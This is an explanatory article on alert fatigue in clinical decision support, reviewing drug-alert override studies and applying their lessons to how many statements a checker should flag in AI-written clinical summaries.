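# Alert Fatigue and How Many Statements to Flag in AI-Written Clinical Summaries

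## Medication alerts, generated summaries and flagged statements

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient while they are making decisions. Much of it takes the form of on-screen alerts, which usually appear while a clinician is ordering a drug or opening a chart. An alert may warn that two drugs interact dangerously or remind the clinician that a blood test is due. Clinicians override most alerts, meaning they continue without taking the recommended action. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates of 49% to 96%. An override can be a mistake or good judgement.

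Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a decline in appropriate responses caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Hospitals have begun to use large language models, programs that generate text, to summarize patient records. The summaries contain some errors, and a second program can flag the statements most likely to be wrong so that a clinician checks them against the record. The worry about alert fatigue now extends to these flags, and someone has to decide how many statements the second program flags.

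### A drug-interaction alert from order to override

A doctor might prescribe sildenafil for erectile dysfunction to a man who already takes tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate. Together the two drugs can lower his blood pressure too far. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) described how the electronic record at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, handled such an order. The software checked the new drug and the patient's active medications against about 5,000 interaction rules. The rules came from commercial databases, and a Partners committee had reviewed them and reduced the false alarms. A match opened a window that named the interaction and often suggested what to do, such as not using the two drugs together.

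The doctor's options then depended on how serious Partners considered the interaction. If it was life-threatening (level 1), the doctor had to stop the interacting drug before continuing. Sildenafil with tamsulosin was level 2, for interactions likely to cause serious injury, so the doctor could either cancel the order or override the alert by picking a reason from a short list. The doctor could promise to monitor the patient or adjust the dose, state that the patient had already tolerated the combination or that no reasonable alternative existed, or choose "other". The order then went through, and the software stored any promise to monitor, but it was up to the doctor to do the monitoring.

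Level 1 and level 2 alerts are interruptive, meaning the clinician must answer or close them before continuing. Partners showed the less serious level 3 interactions as passive alerts, which clinicians could read or ignore without stopping work.

A hospital can also require much more than a click to override an alert. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues studied such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015). The physician had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, and then enter a reason. The hospital's log held 1,449 contraindication alerts for one year, but only 170 remained after the researchers merged repeats, in which the same physician ordered the same pair of drugs for the same patient. Any figure for how many alerts clinicians receive, or what share they override,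 therefore depends on what the researchers count as one alert.

Drug alerts are only some of the messages that clinicians receive. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City, whose software also produced care reminders. These usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. They were based on the patient's age, sex and diagnoses and on the time since the last service, such as a yearly flu vaccine or certain quarterly diabetes tests. A typical clinician there received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Drug alerts prompt clinicians to reconsider an order they have already started, while care reminders point to something that nobody has done yet.

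### What counts as alert fatigue

*Clinical decision support (CDS) alert fatigue*, from the US government's eCQI Resource Center, describes how a clinician who has received too many alerts begins to override or ignore further ones "without attending to them". According to AHRQ PSNet, a federal patient-safety site, the danger is that clinicians then ignore critical alerts along with the meaningless ones.

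Alert fatigue is easy to recognize but hard to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. They proposed measuring it instead as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. Appropriateness matters because a doctor who dismisses fifty irrelevant alerts and acts on the one important alert has a very high override rate but no alert fatigue.

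Researchers also disagree about the cause of alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues separated two explanations that others had tended to treat as one. The first is overload, in which a clinician has too much to sort through at one time and cannot pick out the alerts that matter. The second is desensitization, in which a clinician stops responding to an alert after seeing it repeatedly over weeks or months. Both could be true, but overload is a reason to remove uninformative alerts, while desensitization is a reason to retire old alerts or change how they look. In generated summaries, overload would make twenty flags on one page a problem on the first day, but desensitization could set in even with two flags a page once a clinician had read enough pages.

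### A generated summary from record to signature

A discharge summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened during a hospital stay. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, needs 15 to 30 minutes to write one, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Researchers there built MedAgentBrief to write the first draft, and Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) describe its steps in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*. A language model first writes a short draft from the admission note and the last daily progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adds whatever seems important, and tags each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, the model looks for claims that the notes do not support, and the software turns the tags into references to the source notes.

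From August to October 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed Stanford unit received such drafts by email every morning. They could use, edit or ignore them.

At this point the physician is concerned with two kinds of error. An unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, is one the source record does not back, and an omission is important content from the record that the summary leaves out. Omissions can be harder to notice, as one draft from the Stanford pilot shows. The patient had finished a nine-day course of antibiotics and was given oral antibiotics as a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. The draft described the patient as moving from intravenous to oral antibiotics, which reads as if the same treatment had continued. A physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers later saw no risk in it. A program that checked only for unsupported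 statements would probably have passed the sentence about antibiotics, because the patient did switch drugs.

Some omissions occur because the information is missing from the notes the model reads. A synopsis of the pilot by the medical reference service epocrates, *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), attributes many of the missing items to events after the overnight draft, or to laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes. A checking program that reads the same notes as the summarizer cannot detect these omissions.

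MedAgentBrief checks the text before the physician sees it. Another design leaves the draft unchanged and marks doubtful places for the reader. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind, tested on several sets of medical documents but not yet in a working health system. A checker program compares each sentence of the draft with the record and returns a score. If the score crosses a set threshold, the sentence gets a red flag. The checker also goes through the record and puts a blue flag on any sentence that seems important and seems to be missing from the summary. The red flags resemble drug alerts, since they mark a possible problem with something already on the page, and the blue flags are closer to care reminders.

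The clinician then reads the marked-up draft, checks the record where a flag seems to warrant it, corrects the text and signs. Signing makes the clinician responsible for the whole text, flagged or not. These flags are passive, so a clinician in a hurry can sign without looking at any of them.

### Where clinicians use generated summaries

AI-written summaries, with or without flags, are already routine in many hospitals. Epic, which had more than 42% of the US acute-care hospital market for medical record software in 2024, according to a figure quoted by MedTech Dive, has built them into its product. Around its February 4, 2026, customer event (covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*), Epic announced that clinicians were using its chart-summary feature more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025.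 ECU Health has the summaries in all nine of its hospitals, where case managers use them on daily discharge rounds, according to Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026).

Other hospitals have built their own. Duke's health innovation institute, DIHI (2026), reported that a tool that writes discharge notes about patients' social needs covered 13,491 hospitalizations after its launch in November 2025. The institute also developed a system that sends shift-change summaries to physicians in cardiothoracic intensive care. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) described an assistant that 1,028 people used over five months at a European university hospital. Summarization had been among its most common tasks in the pilot. Users sent less feedback once the assistant was part of ordinary work, so a hospital cannot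 rely on voluntary reports to find the assistant's errors.

Uptake has been uneven. In conference notes titled *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*, the physician CT Lin (2026) recorded that inpatient teams in one health system were delighted with chart summaries, while outpatient use dropped quickly. Stanford used MedAgentBrief routinely until April 2026, then switched it off ahead of a similar tool from its record vendor.

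### One hundred statements, five of them wrong

Suppose a checker reviews 100 summary statements, of which 5 are wrong. The base rate, meaning the share of statements that are wrong before any flagging, is 5%. Real base rates vary with the task and the definition of an error. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found that 1.47% of sentences were unsupported in notes drafted from consultations. Bedi and colleagues found rates between 4.4% and 8.5% across five kinds of document.

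The checker gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the statement is more likely to be wrong. CARE instead scores how well the record supports a sentence, so subtracting its score from 1 converts it to this scale. The checker flags any statement that scores at or above the threshold. The table gives invented but plausible results for the same checker at three thresholds.

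| Threshold | Statements flagged | Wrong statements flagged | Correct statements flagged | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 100% | 20% |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of wrong statements that get a flag. At a threshold of 0.6, it is 4 out of 5. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that mark a real error. At the same threshold, it is 4 out of 10. Flag density is the number of flags per summary or, as here, the share of statements with a flag. Researchers who study alerts use the same ratios. In the definitions that Ray and colleagues collected, an alert system's sensitivity is the share of relevant events that set off an alert, and its positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were supposed to fire.

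The quantities are tied together:

precision = sensitivity × base rate ÷ flag density

At the middle threshold, precision is 0.80 × 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 40%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors. If only 1 statement in 100 were wrong and the checker performed equally well, it would still flag about 6 correct statements in every 100, and precision would fall to around 11%. A summarizer that makes fewer errors therefore makes each flag less likely to be right, unless the checker improves too.

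Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 catches the last two errors but adds 21 flags, 19 of them on correct statements. The extra flags take time to check, and alert research raises the concern that they may also reduce the attention clinicians give each flag.

Flagging more statements can leave more errors in a summary if clinicians pay less attention to each flag. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.6 clinicians correct 90% of flagged errors, and that unflagged errors stay in the text. Of the 5 errors, 4 are flagged, so clinicians fix 3.6 on average. A threshold of 0.3 flags all 5, but clinicians must correct more than 72% of them to fix more than 3.6. If they correct less than that, the lower threshold leaves more errors in the signed summary, which also takes longer to read.

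Flags may also change how clinicians read the unflagged text. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting when a warning appears, from reliance, assuming nothing is wrong when no warning appears. A high threshold keeps flags few and mostly right, which should help compliance. But it leaves 2 of the 5 errors unflagged, and a clinician who relies on the checker may skim past them. How many statements to flag depends on the size of both effects, and the evidence on compliance comes largely from medication alerts.

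## How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right to

The override rates of 49% to 96% that Ancker and colleagues cite come from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2005), a review of 17 papers. Van der Sijs, the lead author, later reprinted the review in a doctoral thesis, with a table of the individual studies. The 49% is from a five-year study of alerts about definite drug allergies, in which the override rate rose to 73%, while the 96% is for drug interactions of medium severity in primary care. The range leaves out some lower figures. Clinicians overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses in one study and 35% of interaction alerts in another. Van der Sijs attributed the 35% to how that software categorized its alerts.

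Two recent meta-analyses averaged override rates across studies of drug-interaction alerts alone. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint covering 44 studies, found an average of 79.8% (margin of error 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found an average of 90% (margin of error 85% to 95%). The two margins of error barely overlap. The 2024 analysis also reported that nearly all the variation between its studies was more than chance would produce, so an average is a poor guide to the override rate at any one hospital.

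Some of the variation comes from how researchers count overrides. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. Most other studies rely on software logs, which can record the first alert as accepted when a physician cancels an order and enters it again an hour later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians had re-entered orders this way.

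### How reviewers judge an override

An override rate measures only how often clinicians override alerts. To find out whether they were right to, reviewers check a sample of overrides against the patients' charts.

Slight and colleagues assessed whether 496 overrides at Partners were appropriate. A physician and a pharmacist screened the drug combinations against reference databases. They classed an override as inappropriate if the combination carried one of several serious risks, such as seizures, bleeding or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Sildenafil with tamsulosin was one example. They considered the other 338 overrides (68.2%) appropriate.

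A pharmacist then read the charts for those 338 overrides to see whether clinicians had done what they said they would. Clinicians who said they would monitor a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had two weeks to order the test. If they said the patient already tolerated the combination, the pharmacist accepted this only if enough time had passed for the newer drug to build up in the body. Clinicians had followed through in 214 cases. When they chose "will monitor as recommended", they did the monitoring in only 43 of 121 cases. If an override counts as appropriate only when the clinician also follows through, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68.2% to 43%. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so neither figure describes a typical prescriber at Partners.

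O'Sullivan and colleagues found that inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, and choices like these probably account for much of that range. Reviewers within a study usually agree. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies and reports agreement between reviewers of 0.79 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yet two of those studies had very different results, even though they looked at drug-interaction alerts from the same three years and had several researchers in common. Reviewers judged 68.2% of overrides appropriate in the Partners study and 12% in the study by Nanji and colleagues. High agreement shows that reviewers applied their study's criteria consistently, but those criteria can differ between studies.

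Samples differ too. The lowest rate of appropriate overrides that Poly and colleagues list for interaction alerts is 0%. It comes from a study of intensive care units that examined overrides for which the clinician had given "inaccurate warning" as the reason. The result indicates how far to trust that reason and shouldn't be generalized to all interaction overrides.

Some studies measure whether alerts were valid and others whether clinicians responded to them appropriately, and the two are easy to confuse. An alert can be accurate and still call for no change, such as when the benefits of combining two drugs outweigh the risk and the patient is already being monitored. Van der Sijs reports that in one early study, reviewers agreed with clinicians in 95.6% of cases where the clinicians had overridden a valid alert. Poly and colleagues list the same study at 63.5%. That figure matches the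 share of alerts that were valid, so it may well measure the alerts' validity rather than the clinicians' decisions.

### Overrides by type of alert

The study by Nanji and colleagues is more useful for comparing types of alert, because the same team judged all of them in the same outpatient practices. The table shows six of the study's eight alert types, with figures from Poly and colleagues. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate.

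| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Preferred substitute drug | 85% | 57% | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

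The allergy alerts themselves seem to be at fault, because clinicians have to dismiss weak matches that the software should have filtered out. Poly and colleagues cite another study in which only about a tenth of allergy alerts concerned a definite and potentially life-threatening match between the drug and the patient's allergy. Most of the others fired because the drug was related to one on the patient's allergy list or was in the same broad group.

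The share of overrides that are appropriate can vary widely even within one type of alert. For kidney alerts in intensive care, Wong and colleagues judged 27% of overrides appropriate in one study and 87.5% in a later one. A hospital therefore has to review its own overrides before deciding which alerts to keep.

Reviewers' judgements do appear to identify the riskier overrides. In the later of those two studies, definite or potential adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. Patients whose clinicians had inappropriately overridden an alert also stayed in intensive care about two days longer. The study was observational, so sicker patients with more complicated drug regimens may explain part of the difference. Even so, most overrides do no visible harm. Van der Sijs found that adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden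 alerts in the three early studies that measured them, and few if any of these events were preventable.

### Poor alerts, tired clinicians or both

Ray and colleagues use the study by Nanji and colleagues to show how a hospital might recognize alert fatigue. Clinicians worn down by alerts would presumably override every type at about the same rate, so the most relevant type would have the most inappropriate overrides. In the practices Nanji and colleagues studied, override rates varied widely by type. Clinicians were apparently distinguishing between alerts but underestimating the interaction alerts, perhaps because those were poorly designed. If so, making the severity of an interaction clearer could help more than reducing the number of alerts, which might also remove some that patients need.

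This reasoning works better for detecting overload than desensitization. A clinician who has seen the same kidney alert every day for a year may dismiss it by habit but still read rarer alerts with care, which would also produce different override rates for different alerts.

The override rate alone doesn't show how well clinicians respond to alerts. Suppose a clinician receives 100 alerts a month, 20 of which call for action. The clinician acts on 18 of those 20 and dismisses the other 82 alerts. The override rate would rise if the hospital added 100 irrelevant alerts and the clinician kept responding just as well. It would also rise if the alerts stayed the same but the clinician began to miss more of the important ones.

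| | Important alerts acted on | Irrelevant alerts dismissed | Override rate | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 18 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 82% | 98% |
| More irrelevant alerts | 18 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 91% | 99% |
| Less attentive clinician | 10 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 90% | 90% |

The override rate rises to about 90% in both scenarios, but only the second involves alert fatigue and a fall in the share of appropriate responses. In a real hospital, the changes in the two scenarios could easily happen together, since irrelevant alerts are thought to cause alert fatigue.

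Most research cannot distinguish between the two scenarios. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, 12 reported the number of alerts and 10 reported the override rate, but only 3 reported whether overrides were appropriate. The only working definition of alert fatigue, by Kane-Gill and colleagues, was the number of alerts, so the first scenario would count as fatigue and the second would not. They proposed a better approach for future studies: counting inappropriate overrides and separately measuring clinicians' mental workload or desensitization.

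Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses. To use this measure, a hospital would first define the appropriate response to each alert, ideally from published evidence. The fall from the baseline would have to be statistically significant, and the hospital would have to allow for other causes, such as a busier season. Ray and colleagues describe the measure as hypothetical. They suggest validating it by checking whether such falls occur where alerts are numerous or irrelevant, and where clinicians show signs of overload, desensitization or distrust.

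Two long records of override rates are hard to interpret without such a measure. The rise from 49% to 73% for allergy alerts might reflect growing fatigue or a drop in the alerts' relevance over the five years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* tracked a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 such alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. The steady rate is some evidence against a general decline in attention to this one alert, but which alerts clinicians dismiss could still have changed.

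The proposed measure also has weaknesses. In the invented example, the clinician goes from missing 2 important alerts to missing 10, but the share of appropriate responses falls by only eight percentage points because most of the alerts are correctly dismissed. A hospital would notice the problem sooner if it tracked the important alerts separately. A more serious weakness is that the baseline relies on Ray and colleagues' assumption that fatigue takes time to develop. If a system overwhelms clinicians from the first day, their responses will already be poor during the baseline period, and the share of appropriate responses won't fall afterwards.

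A hospital can establish a baseline for flagged summaries by recording clinicians' responses from the day it turns the flags on and having a reviewer compare each flagged statement with the patient's record. To detect overload from the first day, it would also need to give different groups of clinicians different numbers of flags.

### Whether alerts help despite the overrides

An alert that clinicians usually override can still improve care if they heed it when it matters. Over three years, clinicians at Partners accepted about 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts, or nearly 10,000.

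*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Only 8 of the 13 randomized trials, which were the more rigorous studies, found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after the alerts or followed it over time. Most of those 56 did not account for seasonal changes, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Results also varied by type of alert. Allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies that tested them separately, alerts based on laboratory results in 9 of 11, and drug-interaction alerts in 5 of 10.

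Four of the studies tested passive alerts, the kind most similar to a flag in a summary, and prescribing improved in all four. However, none was a randomized trial, and clinicians still have a more definite decision to make when they see a passive alert about a prescription than when they see a flagged sentence.

There is much less evidence on patients' health. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. O'Sullivan and colleagues found clinical outcomes in just five of the 44 studies of interaction alerts they reviewed. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) included only randomized trials and prospective studies with a control group. The eight that qualified had 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts had a modest effect on prescribing, but the estimate was so imprecise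 that the true effect could be close to zero. The alerts did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. Death rates were similar with and without alerts, although deaths were too rare for a firm comparison.

The US government review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* is more favorable. It found moderately strong evidence that electronic ordering with medication decision support reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents adverse drug events. But it assessed the whole ordering system, so some of the benefit may come from features other than alerts, such as legible orders.

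A study of five Australian hospitals came closer to isolating the effect of the alerts. All five introduced electronic records, but only two turned on drug-interaction alerts. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts, some from six months before the switch and some from six months after. The alerts made no significant difference to harm or to the number of interactions that pharmacists considered clinically relevant.

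Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, report a related analysis of 1,144 patients who received opioids. Here the alerts did reduce the odds that a patient would receive a potentially interacting combination, by 45%, but clinically relevant combinations were as common as before. Clinicians seem to have heeded the alerts mainly where it made little difference, so even an accepted alert may not help the patient. The same could happen with flags if clinicians correct a wrong date that doesn't matter and leave a wrong dose in place.

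Harm from drug interactions is also rare, which makes any reduction hard to detect. *Drug drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) examined 1,186 admissions to three Australian hospitals that had no interaction alerts. Of the patients, 70.1% had a potential interaction and 42.6% had a clinically relevant one, but only 11 (0.9%) were harmed. If alerts had prevented half of those cases, five or six fewer patients would have been harmed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

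Alerts can only be so precise because harm is rare. In the five-hospital study, 200 of 37,229 potential interactions harmed a patient. If software flagged every potential interaction and never misread a chart, only about one in 186 alerts would concern actual harm. The precision of flags in a summary also depends on what counts as a real error. Most of the statements a checker flags may be unsupported, even if most of them could not hurt a patient.

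## Whether more alerts lower the response to each one

Dismissing irrelevant alerts all day could make a clinician less likely to respond to the next one, even if it is important. In a 2025 survey, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. A survey can't show whether those physicians would read a larger share of alerts if they received fewer. Most evidence on that question comes from the logs of medical record software.

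### What overload and desensitization predict

If overload causes alert fatigue, responses should get worse as soon as alerts pile up, especially uninformative ones. If desensitization causes it, responses to a new alert should be best in the first few weeks and get worse as the months pass, even if it is the only alert on the screen.

| Situation | If overload is the cause | If desensitization is the cause |
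|---|---|---|
| A visit brings six alerts instead of two | Response falls that day | Response hardly changes at first |
| One new alert appears every week for a year | Response stays level | Response declines over the months |
| The number of alerts drops back | Response recovers at once | Response recovers slowly, if at all |
| An old alert gets a new look | Response stays the same | Response improves for a while |

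Some reviews define alert fatigue as desensitization. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes such a definition, and Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, call it "progressive desensitisation". Defining it this way assumes the cause of the decline in response.

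Clinicians may also dismiss a repeated alert because they have already dealt with it, not because of fatigue. The warning about common painkillers for patients who break them down slowly is a likely example. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 60% of these alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. Presumably they saw little reason to stop a drug the patient already seemed to tolerate.

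### A comparison of 112 clinicians

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners, covering 1,266,325 care reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. To test for overload, the researchers checked whether clinicians accepted fewer alerts if they had more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. They couldn't judge over a million alerts by hand, so as a stand-in for uninformative alerts they used repeats, which were alerts that the same clinician received again for the same patient in the same year. Repeats made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts.

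A typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (margin of error 18% to 40%). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats (margin of error 5% to 14%). These are relative differences, so a 30% drop from an acceptance rate of 20% leaves 14%.

A drop of that size would mean that additional reminders do not increase the number accepted. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.60 reminders per visit. With four reminders, the rate would fall to 14% and the number accepted to 0.56. With five, the number accepted would be 0.49. If the drop were at the low end of the margin of error, however, a fourth reminder would raise the number accepted to about 0.66. These figures assume that the additional reminders caused the lower acceptance, which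 the study could not establish.

Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues. But annual totals don't measure how rushed a clinician was on a given day, so someone who worked two very busy days a week would count as having a light workload.

To test for desensitization, the researchers followed six reminders introduced during the study and used for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, the 2012 flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. The drop probably occurred because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three followed no clear pattern.

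### Why the comparison is hard to interpret

Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians with each other, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. A reminder about an overdue blood test may well reappear at the next visit if the clinician doesn't act on it. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, even if the number of reminders did not affect their behavior.

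Clinicians' responses to repeated reminders are just as ambiguous. When a clinician overrode a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient, the chance of overriding it on later occasions was 88%, compared with 52% when the clinician accepted it the first time. Habit could explain the gap, but so could patients who refuse the flu vaccine at every visit.

Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 91% higher for each additional drug alert per visit, which contradicts the overload explanation. If alerts compete for attention, more drug alerts should have lowered acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suspect that differences between patients explain the result, since patients who take many drugs also tend to have complicated illnesses. If such differences can nearly double acceptance, they could also account for part of the 30% drop.

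The results for drug alerts are weak evidence on whether more alerts lower the response to each one, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts and the rate had almost no room to fall. Acceptance was 16% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of alerts that were repeats, but the difference could be due to chance. Acceptance varied far more by type of clinician, with nurse practitioners more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert.

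The test for desensitization was also narrow. It covered only six new reminders, and the clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have become desensitized to reminders in general long before the new ones appeared, which the test could not have detected. The result is still evidence against the idea that clinicians gradually tire of one particular reminder.

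Two smaller studies that they cite fit the overload explanation better. In one, experts reviewed overridden alerts about interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. The experts' reviews are more informative than an acceptance rate because they judged whether clinicians had made the right decision. The other study looked at public health messages sent by email, fax or text. For each additional message per week, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41%.

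### One alert over 36 weeks

The best-known evidence for desensitization comes from an alert that prompted physicians to consider a patient for a clinical trial. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) tracked the responses of 178 physicians over 36 weeks. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as 2.7% a week, but that would have left the rate below 20%. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports a decline of 2.7% every two weeks, which fits the final figure.

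According to the same article, the study covered only 907 alerts, or about five per physician over eight months. So few alerts could hardly have overloaded anyone. Physicians were also seeing other alerts, but the steady decline looks more like desensitization than overload.

Responses may also have fallen because physicians had learned which patients would not qualify for the trial, or had already asked the suitable ones. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses to the alert, which would make sense if suitable patients were running out. All 178 physicians received the alert, so no group saw it less often. The alert also served a research project more than the patient in the room, and physicians might lose interest in it sooner than in a warning about a dangerous dose.

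Longer records give mixed results. Overrides of the painkiller warning stayed level for five years. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centers, where clinicians overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, so the share they accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. Staff and patients' allergy lists change over nine years, so the alerts may have become less relevant or the clinicians less attentive.

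### Studies that found no link with volume

Van der Sijs compared override rates across studies and found no sign that clinicians overrode a larger share of alerts where there were more of them. The comparison is weak because the studies used different software and counted overrides differently.

In *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) studied 2,455 drug interaction and allergy alerts that 461 physicians in one teaching hospital system received over four days. The physicians overrode 93% of the alerts. Those who received more alerts were no more likely to override any given one, and Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the high override rate.

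The study could easily have missed an effect. Physicians saw an average of 1.3 of these alerts a day, so few of them can have received a large number of drug alerts, and the override rate was too high to rise much further. Four days is also too short to observe desensitization. The statistical test was also weaker than it appears. The small correlation would have been statistically significant with 461 physicians, but the reported result implies only about 25 data points, perhaps because the researchers grouped physicians by the number of alerts they had received.

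The response rate per alert can also fall when clinicians respond just as often for each patient, because the same number of responses is divided by more alerts. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* examined a reminder for 19 weeks before and 19 weeks after a redesign. After the redesign, the software showed the reminder an average of 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the response rate per alert fell from about 60% to 14%.

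The same problem could arise with flags. If a checker flags a wrong dose in three places and the clinician corrects all three after reading the first flag, a log of clicks would record the other two flags as ignored. Any study that links a high share of repeated alerts to a low acceptance rate, including the one by Ancker and colleagues, may partly reflect this way of counting.

### The same physicians as alerts accumulate

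A better test would follow the same clinicians while the number of alerts changes, but researchers rarely do this. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 papers on hospital systems in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*. Few of the papers measured clinicians' use of a system at more than one point in time, and those that did usually did so only because they used several research methods. The reviewers excluded another 196 papers because these did not state how long the system had been running.

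Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, come closest to testing whether more alerts lower the response to each one. They studied a passive alert at UCLA Health that appeared when a patient's questionnaire indicated at least mild depression. They counted a response if the physician added a diagnosis, opened clinical guidance or recorded an action, such as starting treatment or making a referral. The data covered 418 physicians and 55,649 visits over 41 months.

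At first, physicians responded to 50% to 60% of the depression alerts. In June 2019, the average number of other reminders in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses to the depression alert then fell gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade that November and before the pandemic shutdown in March 2020, so neither event can have started it.

For each visit, the researchers counted the reminders of any kind that the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. The table shows the estimated response rates, adjusted for differences between physicians and patients.

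| Reminders seen in the previous 90 days | Response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

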